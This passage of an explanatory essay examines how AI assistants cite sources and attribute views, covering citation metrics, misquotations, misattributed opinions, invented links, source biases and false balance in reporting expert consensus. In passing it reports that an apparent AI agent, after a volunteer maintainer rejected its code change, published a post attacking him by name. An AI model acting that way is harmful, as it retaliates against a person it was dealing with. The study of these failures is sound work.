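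Other researchers study how many viewpoints an answer covers. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "Overton pluralism" for including the whole range of reasonable views in an answer. This is a sensible goal for disputes about values, where there may be no expert to name and people mostly want to see their own view described fairly. It isn't enough for a dispute about jobs, because an answer could include every reasonable view, credit each one to "some people", and leave the reader unaware that most specialists hold the same one.

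## Tying a view to its holder, and how often that fails

An assistant needs something David Neumark wrote or said before it reports that he thinks minimum wages reduce employment. Developers use the word "grounding" for tying an assistant's statements to documents that support them. Full grounding takes four steps: the assistant finds documents, writes a claim, cites a document for it, and tests whether the document supports the claim. Some systems skip the test, and readers can't tell from a link whether the system ran it.

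### Reading first or citing afterwards

A system's citations are also more likely to support its answer if it reads sources before writing than if it writes from memory and then looks for pages to attach. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches using an early version of ChatGPT and questions that Wikipedia could answer. When the model read five passages before writing, the passages it cited fully supported about 74% of its sentences. When it wrote from memory and a separate program attached the closest-matching passage to each sentence, only about 27% were fully supported. The answers contained almost the same share of the expected facts (40% and 38%), so nearly all of the difference was in the citations.

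These percentages come from ALCE, a benchmark that Gao and colleagues built to score citations automatically. The models they tested are long out of date, but researchers still use the two measures.

Citation recall is the share of an answer's sentences that are supported by the passages they cite. A sentence scores 1 if it cites at least one passage and the cited passages together establish it, and 0 otherwise.

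Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their sentences. A citation scores 0 if its sentence scored 0, or if the cited passage doesn't support the sentence by itself and the sentence's other sources are enough without it. Every other citation scores 1. All these scores come from a language model trained to classify whether one text implies another.

Here is an invented answer of four sentences, with invented sources:

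| Sentence | Sources | What the sources contain | Do they support the sentence? | Citations that score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large fast-food chains in California must pay $20 an hour, while the federal minimum is $7.25. | A, B | A gives California's rate, B the federal rate | Yes | A, B |
| Clemens and colleagues estimate that California's increase cost jobs. | C, D | C is their paper, D an article about burger prices | Yes | C |
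| Dube estimates that it had almost no effect. | E | E announces the increase and gives no estimates | No | None |
| Economists still disagree about the size of the effect. | None | Nothing | No | None |

Two of the four sentences have enough support, so citation recall is 2/4, or 50%. Three of the five citations score 1, so citation precision is 3/5, or 60%. A and B both count because the first sentence needs both, but D doesn't count because C is enough without it. The last sentence is true but lowers recall because it cites nothing. If the assistant added Dube's paper to the third sentence and kept E, recall would rise to 75% and precision to 4/6, or 67%.

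A system can do better on one measure and worse on the other. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a recall of 61% and a precision of 58% for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. When a much smaller model chose the citations for the same answers, recall fell to 55% and precision rose to 66%.

Neither measure gives an assistant credit for naming anyone. If the third sentence in the table began "Some economists estimate", papers by many different economists could support it. Because it names Dube, it needs a source that shows what Dube thinks. An assistant could therefore score higher by being vague about who holds a view.

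### Citing a page the model didn't rely on

A source can support a sentence without having influenced it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the model also relied on that document to produce the statement. For example, a model can answer from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany. If it then cites a page that confirms this, the citation is correct but not faithful. If it cites a page about Berlin's nightlife because the page contains the word "Berlin", the citation is neither correct nor faithful.

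Wallat and colleagues tested this on Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer from documents. They had it answer real search questions with citations, then pasted a short phrase it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of another document and asked the question again. Without context, the pasted phrase supported no claim, so the researchers treated a citation to the altered document as a sign that the model was matching words to an answer it already had.

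When researchers altered a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of the cases in which it repeated the original statement. The rate was 57% for relevant documents the model hadn't cited before, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

The 57% figure is how often one model cited documents that the researchers had altered to induce citations, not the share of an assistant's citations that are unfaithful. A document that was already about penguins may also be a fairly reasonable one to cite for a statement about penguins. But that doesn't easily explain the 12% figure for random documents.

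For a reader who opens the link, correctness probably matters more than faithfulness, since the page supports the claim regardless of why the model cited it. But a model that cites unfaithfully may give too little weight to pages that contradict what it learned in training. If an economist changed sides last year, a model trained on the old position could present it as the economist's current view, correctly cite an old paper that supports it, and ignore the new paper.

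### Why a name needs a stricter test

Supporting a claim and showing who believes it are different things. David Harsanyi's article about the Clark Center polls quotes Paul Krugman's view that only a minority of economists expected large job losses from a $15 minimum wage, but does so to dispute it. An assistant that retrieved the article could credit the view to any of three parties:

| Who the assistant credits with the view | Is the view in the article? | Does that party hold it? |
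|---|---|---|
| David Harsanyi | Yes | No, he quotes it to dispute it |
| The Clark Center | Yes | Not on this evidence; it ran the polls, and the summary is Krugman's |
| Paul Krugman | Yes | Yes, as of 2021 |

A program that checked only whether the article contains the view would pass all three. A test for named attribution also has to check whether the source credits the view to this person or to someone the person is quoting, and whether the person accepts the view or only describes it. Krugman wrote about *large* job losses, so the test also has to check whether the assistant kept the strength of the claim. And it should check the date, because a column from 2021 can't show what its writer thinks now.

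ALCE partly tests attribution, because it checks whole sentences, including any names in them. A careful judge would reject "Harsanyi thinks only a minority of economists expect large job losses." But a program that first reduces each sentence to its factual core, as some do, will remove the name before checking anything.

An answer would pass if it said, "Paul Krugman wrote in 2021 that only a minority of economists expected a $15 minimum wage to cause large job losses. David Harsanyi called this misleading." The article supports both sentences, and each view is attributed to the person who holds it.

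### Wrong links

The simplest failure is a link to a page that doesn't exist. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tried to open web addresses taken from the answers of ten systems. If a page failed to load, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted the address as invented if the archive had no copy. By this measure, between 3% and 13% of each system's addresses were invented. The archive is incomplete, so a few of these pages may once have existed.

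Rao and colleagues report that "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports, invent web addresses more often than ordinary assistants with web search (10.7% against 4.8%). But they tested only two such agents, and most of the addresses came from Google's, which is built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and invented 13.3% of them. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight ordinary assistants. So the difference may reflect Google's agent more than deep research in general.

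This kind of error is fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify 10–20% of addresses, often because a website blocked it, though most of those pages existed. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept giving addresses that the tool had flagged.

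A reference can point to a real publication and still be the wrong one. *BizSage* (2026) describes a check of references in literature surveys by several research agents, including the researchers' own system, BizSage. None of BizSage's 894 references were invented, while InternAgent-1.5 invented five and EvoScientist two. But about 40% of InternAgent-1.5's real references came from unrelated fields, which would have been missed by checking only whether each publication existed.

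Invented references may also be rarer on settled subjects. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) cites a test in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its academic references, but the questions were about science with a broad consensus, so the result is a poor guide to disputed questions.

Even a page on the right subject may not support the answer that cites it. In 2026 the AI company Oumi analysed Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above Google's search results, and found that about half contained facts that their sources didn't support. According to Search Engine Land, Oumi ran 4,326 searches based on a standard test of factual questions, and accuracy rose from 85% to 91% when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. But among the correct answers, The Decoder reports, the share that their links didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. These figures imply that the share of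 all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40%.

Google's answers therefore became more reliable and harder to check. Google disputes the analysis, and Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews* quotes a spokesperson saying it "has serious holes". The standard is also strict, since an answer fails if the linked pages don't support every part of it. Missing support may not matter much for an ordinary fact, because readers can confirm it on other pages. It matters more for a named view, because the missing detail may be who said it.

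### Altered quotations

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest studies of how assistants treat their sources. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, and rated 2,709 answers. They found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of answers and a significant problem with sources in 31%.

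Gemini accounts for much of the second figure. Its answers had significant sourcing problems 72% of the time, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini the overall rate would have been about 18%.

The journalists also checked the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation and found significant problems with the quotations in 12% of them. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least.

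Some of the altered quotations kept roughly the original meaning. Sharon Graham, the leader of the British trade union Unite, had spoken of "savage pay cuts". Perplexity changed this to "drastic pay reductions" but kept the quotation marks. A reader would understand Graham's position but be misled about her wording.

Others changed what the speaker had said. The European Parliament had declared that the criteria for joining the European Union "are not up for negotiation". Perplexity misquoted this as "remain unmet", which is a judgment about Türkiye rather than a statement about the rules, and did not attribute the quotation to the Parliament.

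A model can pick up this kind of error from people. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as denouncing a "stupid trade war". Trudeau's words were "It's a very stupid thing to do." A Canadian journalist who checked the answer suspected that the mistake came from news reports, several of which had said that Trudeau denounced a "stupid" trade war, with quotation marks around only that one word.

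### Views credited to the wrong party

An assistant can also quote words accurately but name the wrong speaker. When asked about an agreement on Ukraine's minerals, ChatGPT said President Volodymyr Zelensky had called it "balanced and fair". The speaker was Yulia Svyrydenko, then the economy minister, as the article ChatGPT cited correctly reported. Zelensky is much more prominent, so a model that predicts likely words might well produce his name even with the correct one in its input.

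In several cases in the EBU study, an assistant credited a view to the news organisation that reported it. Copilot attributed a finding that climate change had increased the risk of fires around Los Angeles to "an analysis by ZDFheute", the news service of a German broadcaster. The finding came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. A reader who wanted to judge it would have looked into ZDFheute's expertise instead of Barnes's.

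In another answer, Gemini combined this mistake with vague attribution. Asked whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator, it wrote that "critics, including SVT and other news sources" thought his reforms had undermined democratic institutions. SVT, Sweden's public broadcaster, is supposed to be impartial and had only reported the criticism. Naming SVT made the answer worse, because "critics argue" would have been true.

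An assistant can even attribute a view to a source that said nothing on the question. When Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, it concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

The study's closest measure of wrongly credited views is the 6% of answers with significant problems in separating opinion from fact, but that figure also includes opinions that the assistant stated as facts. The journalists noted false or uncheckable claims about sources, such as "according to CBC News" with no link to CBC, in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's.

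The study's design probably raised these figures. Most questions came with an instruction such as "Use CBC News sources where possible", and the EBU suspects that Gemini responded by adding the broadcaster's name without using its articles. The journalists were also judging how assistants had treated their own employers. The models are now old. BBC journalists had run a similar test six months earlier, and the share of answers in which they found significant problems of any kind fell from 51% in that test to 37% in this one. The EBU seems not to have published a later round, since it was still using the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

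A more direct test is to give an assistant some text and ask where it came from. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes such a test, run by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University in February 2025. The researchers took excerpts from 200 news articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked eight AI search tools for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. They chose only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results.

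The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts, and 154 of Grok 3's links led to error pages. Some publishers had blocked some of the tools, which would excuse a refusal but not a wrong answer. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles and signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers.

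Few people use an assistant this way, so the 60% is weak evidence of how often everyday answers credit the wrong publisher. It is more relevant when a user reads a vague answer and asks "Who said that?", because finding a name to fit existing text is close to the task these tools did so badly. Current models would surely do better, but we can't tell how much better from the Tow Center's figures.

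### Testing whether models know people's positions

Models might need less retrieval if they could reliably recall who holds which view. In *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) assembled data that could help test this. They use "factual opinions" to mean statements about public figures' verifiable positions, such as "Joe Biden supports prioritizing green energy". Biden's support is a matter of fact, even though people can disagree about whether green energy deserves priority.

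Cao and colleagues' dataset has 2,178 positions held by 261 American public figures. It comes from OnTheIssues, a website that uses speeches, votes and policy decisions to label each person as supporting or opposing a policy. To see whether a model knew a position, they asked it to choose from "support", "oppose", "neutral" and "unsure".

The dataset can't measure how often models get positions wrong. Cao and colleagues wanted to study whether someone could tamper with a model's knowledge, so they removed every position that their two small models didn't already get right. They also removed people with neutral positions or none. A test of attribution would need to keep both, because it should detect when a model assigns an opinion to someone who has never expressed one.

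Politicians are also an easy case, because thousands of articles repeat their positions, and those positions are simple enough to describe as "support" or "oppose". Those labels would be a poor summary of a labour economist's work.

### What it costs the person named

On February 13, 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published a story about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular programming library. Shambaugh had rejected a code change from what appeared to be an AI agent, which then published a post attacking him by name. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the story credited Shambaugh's blog with sentences he had never written. In one, he supposedly predicted that people would find it harder to tell human intentions from machine output.

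Benj Edwards, the reporter responsible, said he had been working with a fever. By his account, which Dupré reports in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, he tried to extract exact quotations from the blog with an AI tool, and when it failed he asked ChatGPT why. He ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words and mistook it for the original. Ars Technica retracted the story and apologised to Shambaugh, and its editor wrote in the *Editor’s Note* (2026) that "Direct quotations must always reflect what a source actually said." Dupré reports that Ars Technica also dismissed Edwards.

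Edwards covered AI for a living, and the real words were on a public web page. Shambaugh could at least see the article and object to it. If an assistant misquotes someone in a private conversation, that person will probably never find out, and the next user may get a different answer. Shao suggests that people may also challenge false AI output less often because it often has no identifiable author.

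If a false statement damages someone's reputation, that person may be able to sue for defamation. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025. The journalist had soon realised that the output was false, ChatGPT came with warnings about errors, and Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he was harmed. A court might decide differently if a reader had believed the accusation and acted on it. In August 2025, Meta settled with Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who had sued because Meta's assistant falsely placed him at the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

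Both men complained of false accusations of crime or serious misconduct. If an assistant reversed an economist's conclusion about whether minimum wages reduce employment, defamation law would probably do little for the economist, because neither view is disgraceful. Developers therefore have a weaker legal incentive to attribute such views correctly than to prevent false accusations of crime.

People with no public role have more to lose from false statements about them and fewer ways to respond. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI on behalf of a Norwegian man. ChatGPT had falsely said that he murdered two of his children, and had mixed this with true details such as his home town. European data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, and noyb argued that a general warning about mistakes doesn't meet this requirement.

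Private people's opinions now often appear in answers because assistants draw on social media. Reddit supplied 18% of GPT-5.1's links in one of the tests by Rao and colleagues, and The Decoder reports that Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most common sources in Google's AI Overviews. A search about California's fast-food law could easily return a post by a restaurant worker who had lost shifts.

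An assistant that reports a restaurant worker's view from a Reddit post shouldn't name the worker, even if the post carries a full name. Unlike an economist's name, the worker's would give readers almost nothing to look up, and it could get the worker into trouble with an employer. "A restaurant worker writing on Reddit" is enough to show that this is one person's experience. The assistant might also leave out the link, although readers then couldn't check the post. Or it might rely on a published survey of workers instead.

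### What an assistant can do instead

Misquotation is the easiest of these failures to prevent. The software around the model can search the retrieved page for the exact words and remove the quotation marks if the words aren't there. Better still, the model can mark the passage to be quoted and let the software copy it. Either method would have caught the changes to Sharon Graham's words, and the same check on Shambaugh's blog would have stopped the Ars Technica story. Translated quotations are harder to check because their words won't match the page. The assistant can paraphrase them or say that the translation is its own.

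The assistant needs a passage that connects the view to the person, because matching the words doesn't establish who said them. It should keep that passage with the sentence it writes. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) similarly proposes that research agents link every key claim to specific evidence and leave contradictions visible. ALCE used passages of about 100 words as sources, partly because people find these easier to check than whole web pages. A reader could see in seconds that the passage about the Los Angeles fires quotes Clair Barnes and not ZDF.

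If the page doesn't make clear who holds a view, the assistant can name the document. "An article on ZDF's website reports that climate change increased the risk" is safer than "ZDF believes", because it is accurate as long as the article exists and reports this. Naming the document is less informative than naming the researcher, but it still gives the reader a source to start from.

When the assistant has neither a person nor a document to cite, it can say that it couldn't confirm who holds the view. Assistants seldom make such admissions. In the EBU study, they declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. The EBU cites OpenAI research for a likely reason, which is that training and testing reward a model for guessing, because a guess is sometimes right and an admission of ignorance earns no points. Developers could discourage guessed names by penalising a wrong name more heavily than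 a missing one.

When an assistant admits that it can't name anyone who holds a view, it should also say whether it searched. A search might easily produce a name if it hasn't tried one. If it searched and found nobody, the view may not belong in the answer.

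## Choosing whom to name and showing how many agree

An assistant can credit every view to the right person and still mislead. It has to choose someone to represent each side, usually from many candidates. Its choices also suggest how much support each side has, even if the answer contains no numbers.

### Which sources models favour

When two sources contradict each other, a model may choose one because of who published it. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested this on 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They showed each model two tables about the same fictional person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and each came from an invented source, such as a civil registry or a social media user. The researchers measured how much adding the sources shifted the model towards one answer.

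Overall, the models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals. Eleven of the 13 ranked government agencies and newspapers above ordinary people and social media users. The models also tended to favour accounts with more followers and newspapers with more readers.

This order makes sense for a date of birth, which a civil registry should have on record, but less sense for a disputed question. A government that has just raised the minimum wage has an interest in reporting that no jobs were lost, and one labour economist may know more about the effect on jobs than any newspaper.

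The order was also easy to overturn. When the researchers included the same social media user's table twice, all the models switched from the government's version to the user's. Separate copies from two different users had a similar effect. But when the researchers listed both users above a single copy, the models mostly kept the government's version. The models responded much more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it. An assistant whose search returns five copies of one press release might therefore give it far too much weight. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough.

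Schuster and colleagues used only English, made the models choose between fixed answers and didn't test the newest models. They also measured which answer a model picks, and a model might follow a different pattern when choosing whom to name.

### Prestige and fame

*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether prestige affects which research a model recommends. The researchers gave eight models 250 questions about computer science, each with ten papers, and asked for the paper that best addressed the question. They then swapped signs of prestige, such as authors, journal or conference, and citation counts, between high- and low-prestige papers, leaving the titles and abstracts the same. After the swap, 39.2% of the recommendations changed, though only 22% to 27% did for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6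 and Gemini 3 Flash.

Some of these recommendations might have changed without any attraction to prestige, because a model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. In another version of the test, the researchers gave inflated credentials to middling papers. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose those papers slightly less often than expected by chance, while Qwen 2.5, a small model, chose them 43% more often.

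A strict instruction to ignore prestige reduced the share of changed recommendations from 44% to 31%. Mentions of prestige in the models' explanations fell much more, from 32% to 8%. An assistant's stated reason for choosing a source may therefore leave out something that influenced the choice.

Models also favour famous work when they suggest references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined references from ten models and kept only the real ones. Depending on the model, the median reference had between 359 and 1,132 citations, compared with 50 to 100 for the median paper in the same fields. This comparison exaggerates the bias, because people also cite well-known papers much more than typical ones. The two models whose references were least famous also invented references most often, so pushing a model towards obscure research could produce more fabrications.

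Fame seems to influence models' choice of sources more than some other characteristics do. According to *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), earlier experiments found that models strongly favour highly cited papers and prestigious journals, while biases by country, gender and ethnicity are weaker than in real citations or even slightly corrected. The results were less reassuring in *Whose Name Comes Up?* (2025), where Barolo, Valentin and colleagues asked six open-weight models to name physics experts. The models mostly named real scientists, but favoured senior, highly cited ones and named too few Asian scientists.

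Fame is some evidence that a person is worth naming. Other economists, for example, have probably spent more time looking for mistakes in a famous economist's work than in an unknown one's. But citations take years to build up, so an assistant that always names the most cited person on each side will tend to report an old version of the dispute.

### Sources in English

English-language sources often displace local ones. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 questions based on that day's BBC reporting in English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. The chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any other site. Even for questions in Hindi, it received 3.1% of citations, more than any Hindi-language outlet. (That is still a small share, and Hindi outlets together may have received more.)

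The language of an assistant's sources can change its answer. A BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language sources gave 10–12%, and chatbots that relied on those sources got the question wrong. In a dispute, an assistant that relied on English sources could similarly miss the local people arguing about it.

*Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI models with three ordinary search engines on 1,901 events in nine countries. Only 41.3% of the news sources that search engines gave local users were local, and the share from the AI models was even lower, by 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points.

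The gap is larger for languages with less written material online. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, reports that 38.0% of citations for questions in Japanese and Spanish went to sites with national web addresses, compared with 3.3% for Twi and Nepali. But web addresses are a crude measure. When the researchers also counted pages in the user's language on foreign sites, the share for Twi rose from 2.5% to 37.6%.

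### Who invented the radio?

The language of a question can also change which people an assistant names. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models in twelve languages about 21 inventions and discoveries with rival claimants from different countries. They analysed 75,896 answers.

The models usually acknowledged the dispute. Only 4.6% of answers named one claimant as if the matter were settled and left out the rivals. The rate was 3.1% for questions that named two claimants, such as "Was the radio invented by Popov or by Marconi?", and 11.2% for open questions, such as "Who invented the radio?" Most of the questions were of the first kind, but the open ones are a better guide to ordinary use, because people who have never heard of a rival can't name one in their question.

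The rate also depended on the invention. It was 23.6% for insulin, where Frederick Banting is much better known than the Romanian scientist Nicolae Paulescu, and 0% for calculus, where Newton's dispute with Leibniz is famous.

The table shows how often the models named some of the claimants, depending on the language of the question.

| Claimant | Invention | Language of the claimant's country | Named when asked in that language | Named when asked in other languages |
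|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov | Radio | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng | Printing with movable type | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont | Airplane | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Antonio Meucci | Telephone | Italian | 89% | 83% |
| The Wright brothers | Airplane | English | 99% | 98% |

A Russian speaker therefore usually hears about Popov, while other users hear about him only half the time. The models almost always named the Wright brothers, whatever the language. The pattern remained after Guey and colleagues accounted for the length of the answers and for how heavily each country commemorates its inventor.

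Language models classified the answers, and no human coders checked a sample, although two models from different companies agreed on 98.4% of decisions about who an answer had named. The models being tested replied in the language of the question, so the study can't separate the effect of reading Russian from that of writing it. An answer could also name Popov without crediting him with the invention.

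It isn't wrong for an assistant to mention Popov to Russians, but users who ask in another language may not learn that he has a claim, and the answer gives no sign that it would have been different in Russian. An assistant could reduce the problem by searching for rival claimants in the relevant languages before it answers. The audit covered only inventions and discoveries, but something similar could easily happen with living experts. For example, a question about India's minimum wage, asked in English, might produce the names of two Americans.

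The best person to name is usually someone who has worked on the exact question and whom others on the same side would accept as a spokesperson. Naming a weak or eccentric supporter makes the position look weak, even if the assistant quotes that person accurately. An assistant can also tell the reader why it chose someone, for example by writing "Arindrajit Dube, who co-wrote a review of 72 studies".

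### Two experts and a table of numbers

Naming one expert on each side creates false balance when nearly all experts are on one side. An obvious remedy is to say how many experts are on each side. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether this is enough.

In one experiment, 393 Americans each read one statement about economics and saw what percentage of a panel of economists agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. It was the same University of Chicago panel that answered the minimum wage polls of 2015 and 2021. Koehler chose two statements on which the panel largely agreed and two on which it was divided:

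| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax is a cheaper way to cut emissions than policies such as fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times raises consumer welfare | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Technology and automation are a central reason why median wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

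Some participants saw only the percentages. Others also read a short comment from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed, and Koehler told them how the comments had been chosen. The comments shouldn't have affected anyone's estimate of how much the panel agreed, since the percentages already showed that.

On the carbon tax and taxi fares, people who read the comments thought the economists agreed less than those who didn't, and were less inclined to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on the two issues that divided the economists. It also didn't matter whether the percentages came before or after the comments.

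The effect was fairly small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in how much agreement people perceived. It was also unclear on one of Koehler's three measures, which asked people to predict how many of 20 more economists would agree. People may have remembered the percentages well enough to make this prediction but still felt that the experts were divided.

Koehler found the same pattern in three experiments in which people saw how many critics had liked a film and, in some cases, extracts from the best and worst reviews. The extracts made it harder for people to tell films that critics loved from films that divided critics. The effect was largest in the experiment that made participants rate each extract, which ensured that they read it. Koehler suggests that the effect might also be larger outside the laboratory, where comments can attract more attention than a background statistic.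 If an AI assistant gave the percentage who agree in half a sentence and then spent a paragraph on each side's argument, the arguments would probably attract more attention than the percentage.

Koehler presented the economists as anonymous silhouettes, so the experiments don't show whether naming them would change the effect. A famous dissenter might increase it, and an obscure one might reduce it.

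Numbers can still help. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes experiments in which telling readers about the broad expert consensus led them to give less weight to people who deny climate change. This is compatible with Koehler's results. If an answer already quotes both sides, adding the consensus helps, but readers may still think experts agree less than if they had been told only the consensus.

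On the minimum wage, naming David Neumark and Arindrajit Dube probably does little harm, because economists are divided. An assistant should be more careful about naming one expert on each side when most experts agree.

### Does telling people the consensus work?

Researchers have studied this mostly for climate change. According to *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, a frequently cited figure is that about 97% of publishing climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, while the public's estimates are around 57–67%. Some researchers call people's estimate of this agreement a "gateway belief" because they think correcting it also changes people's other beliefs about climate change and their support for action.

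The legal scholar Dan Kahan disputed this in 2017. Reanalysing a well-known experiment, Kahan argued that people who saw a message about the consensus gave higher estimates of it, but that their beliefs about climate change and support for action barely differed from those of people who hadn't seen the message. Supporters of the gateway theory replied that Kahan had discussed the evidence selectively and left out studies that supported the theory.

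This dispute matters a lot to campaigners but less to an AI assistant. If a user asks what climate scientists think, the assistant should describe their opinions accurately. A count that helps it do this has succeeded, even if the user's views on carbon taxes don't change.

People can also distrust a report of how many experts agree. *Disagreeing on Whether Agreement Is Persuasive* (Votruba and Kwan, 2015) found that greater agreement among experts made a recommendation more persuasive on uncontroversial issues. But on the Affordable Care Act, which divides Americans by party, greater agreement made it less persuasive when readers knew nothing about the group. They assumed that a group so united in favour of the law contained more Democrats. So an assistant that reports the view of "95% of experts" without saying which experts may lose the trust of the readers it most needs to inform.

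### Ninety-five experts out of a hundred

Suppose a survey of 100 climate economists finds that 95 think a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules, and five disagree. Ana Ruiz is one of the 95 and Tom Hale is one of the five. (The survey and both economists are invented.) An assistant could write:

> Ana Ruiz says a carbon tax is the cheaper way to cut emissions. Tom Hale says it isn't.

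Both attributions are accurate. But a reader who takes Ruiz and Hale for two typical economists will be badly misled. If you pick two of the 100 at random, the chance of getting one from each side is

2 × (95/100) × (5/99) ≈ 9.6%.

If the economists were split 50–50, the chance would be about 50.5%. A mixed pair is therefore about five times as likely when the group is evenly divided, and a reader who assumed the pair was random would reasonably conclude that economists are divided. But the assistant deliberately picked one from each side. It could have written the same two sentences whether five economists disagreed or fifty, so the sentences don't show how many are on each side.

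The assistant could use vague attribution instead:

> Most economists say a carbon tax is the cheaper way to cut emissions.

This shows proportion better, since the reader at least learns which side is larger. But "most" could mean only 51 economists out of 100, and the reader has nothing to check.

With counted attribution alone, the answer becomes:

> In a 2026 survey of 100 climate economists, 95 agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules, and five disagreed.

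Based on Koehler's evidence, this version is the most likely to give readers an accurate impression of how much economists agree. It omits their reasons, though, and doesn't name the five, so a curious reader can't look them up.

The assistant could add a representative of each side:

> In a 2026 survey of 100 climate economists, 95 agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules. Ana Ruiz, one of the 95, argues that a tax lets companies find the cheapest cuts themselves. Tom Hale, one of the five who disagreed, argues that no government would set the tax high enough.

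This version is the most informative, but it is also similar to what made Koehler's participants underestimate agreement. It might help to keep "one of the five" next to Hale's name and to give the majority more space, as Wikipedia's rule on proportion would require. Koehler proposes testing whether the effect shrinks when the number of comments on each side matches the split. For this survey, that would mean 19 supporters for every dissenter, which is too many for a short answer, but an assistant could name two supporters and keep Hale's argument brief.

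For a short factual question, the count alone is probably best. Names are more useful when the user asks for the arguments or wants to know why anyone disagrees.

### What a usable count needs

A count should come with a description of the group. The Leipzig Declaration of 1995, which claimed to refute the scientific consensus on climate change, had 105 signatories. According to *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, many of them worked in unrelated fields and 12 denied having signed it, so calling them "more than 100 experts" would have been misleading. The Chicago panel is far better, but Koehler notes that its members come from elite American universities and have varied specialities, so its polls aren't surveys of labour economists.

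The assistant also needs to keep the question's exact wording, including qualifiers such as "noticeably" in the minimum wage poll that Koehler used. Koehler's percentages leave out panel members who gave no opinion or didn't respond, and an assistant should say so if it compares these percentages with polls that include those members.

The response rate can matter even more. Suppose the survey went to 400 climate economists and only those 100 replied. The share of all 400 who agree could then be anywhere from 24% (if all the others disagree) to 99% (if all the others agree). Neither extreme is likely, but economists who felt strongly about carbon taxes may have been more willing to answer. *What People Believe about How Memory Works* points out that any survey that some people don't answer risks sampling an unusual group. News reports often leave out response rates, so the assistant may have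 to find the original survey.

Finally, an assistant that reports how many people agree should say when they were counted. *What People Believe about How Memory Works* gives the example of memories of shocking events, which psychologists in the 1970s thought were accurate. Psychologists now know that even vivid memories can be distorted. An assistant that reported a 1970s survey as what "psychologists think" would mislead its readers.

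Even a good count doesn't show whether the experts reached their views independently.

### When nobody has counted

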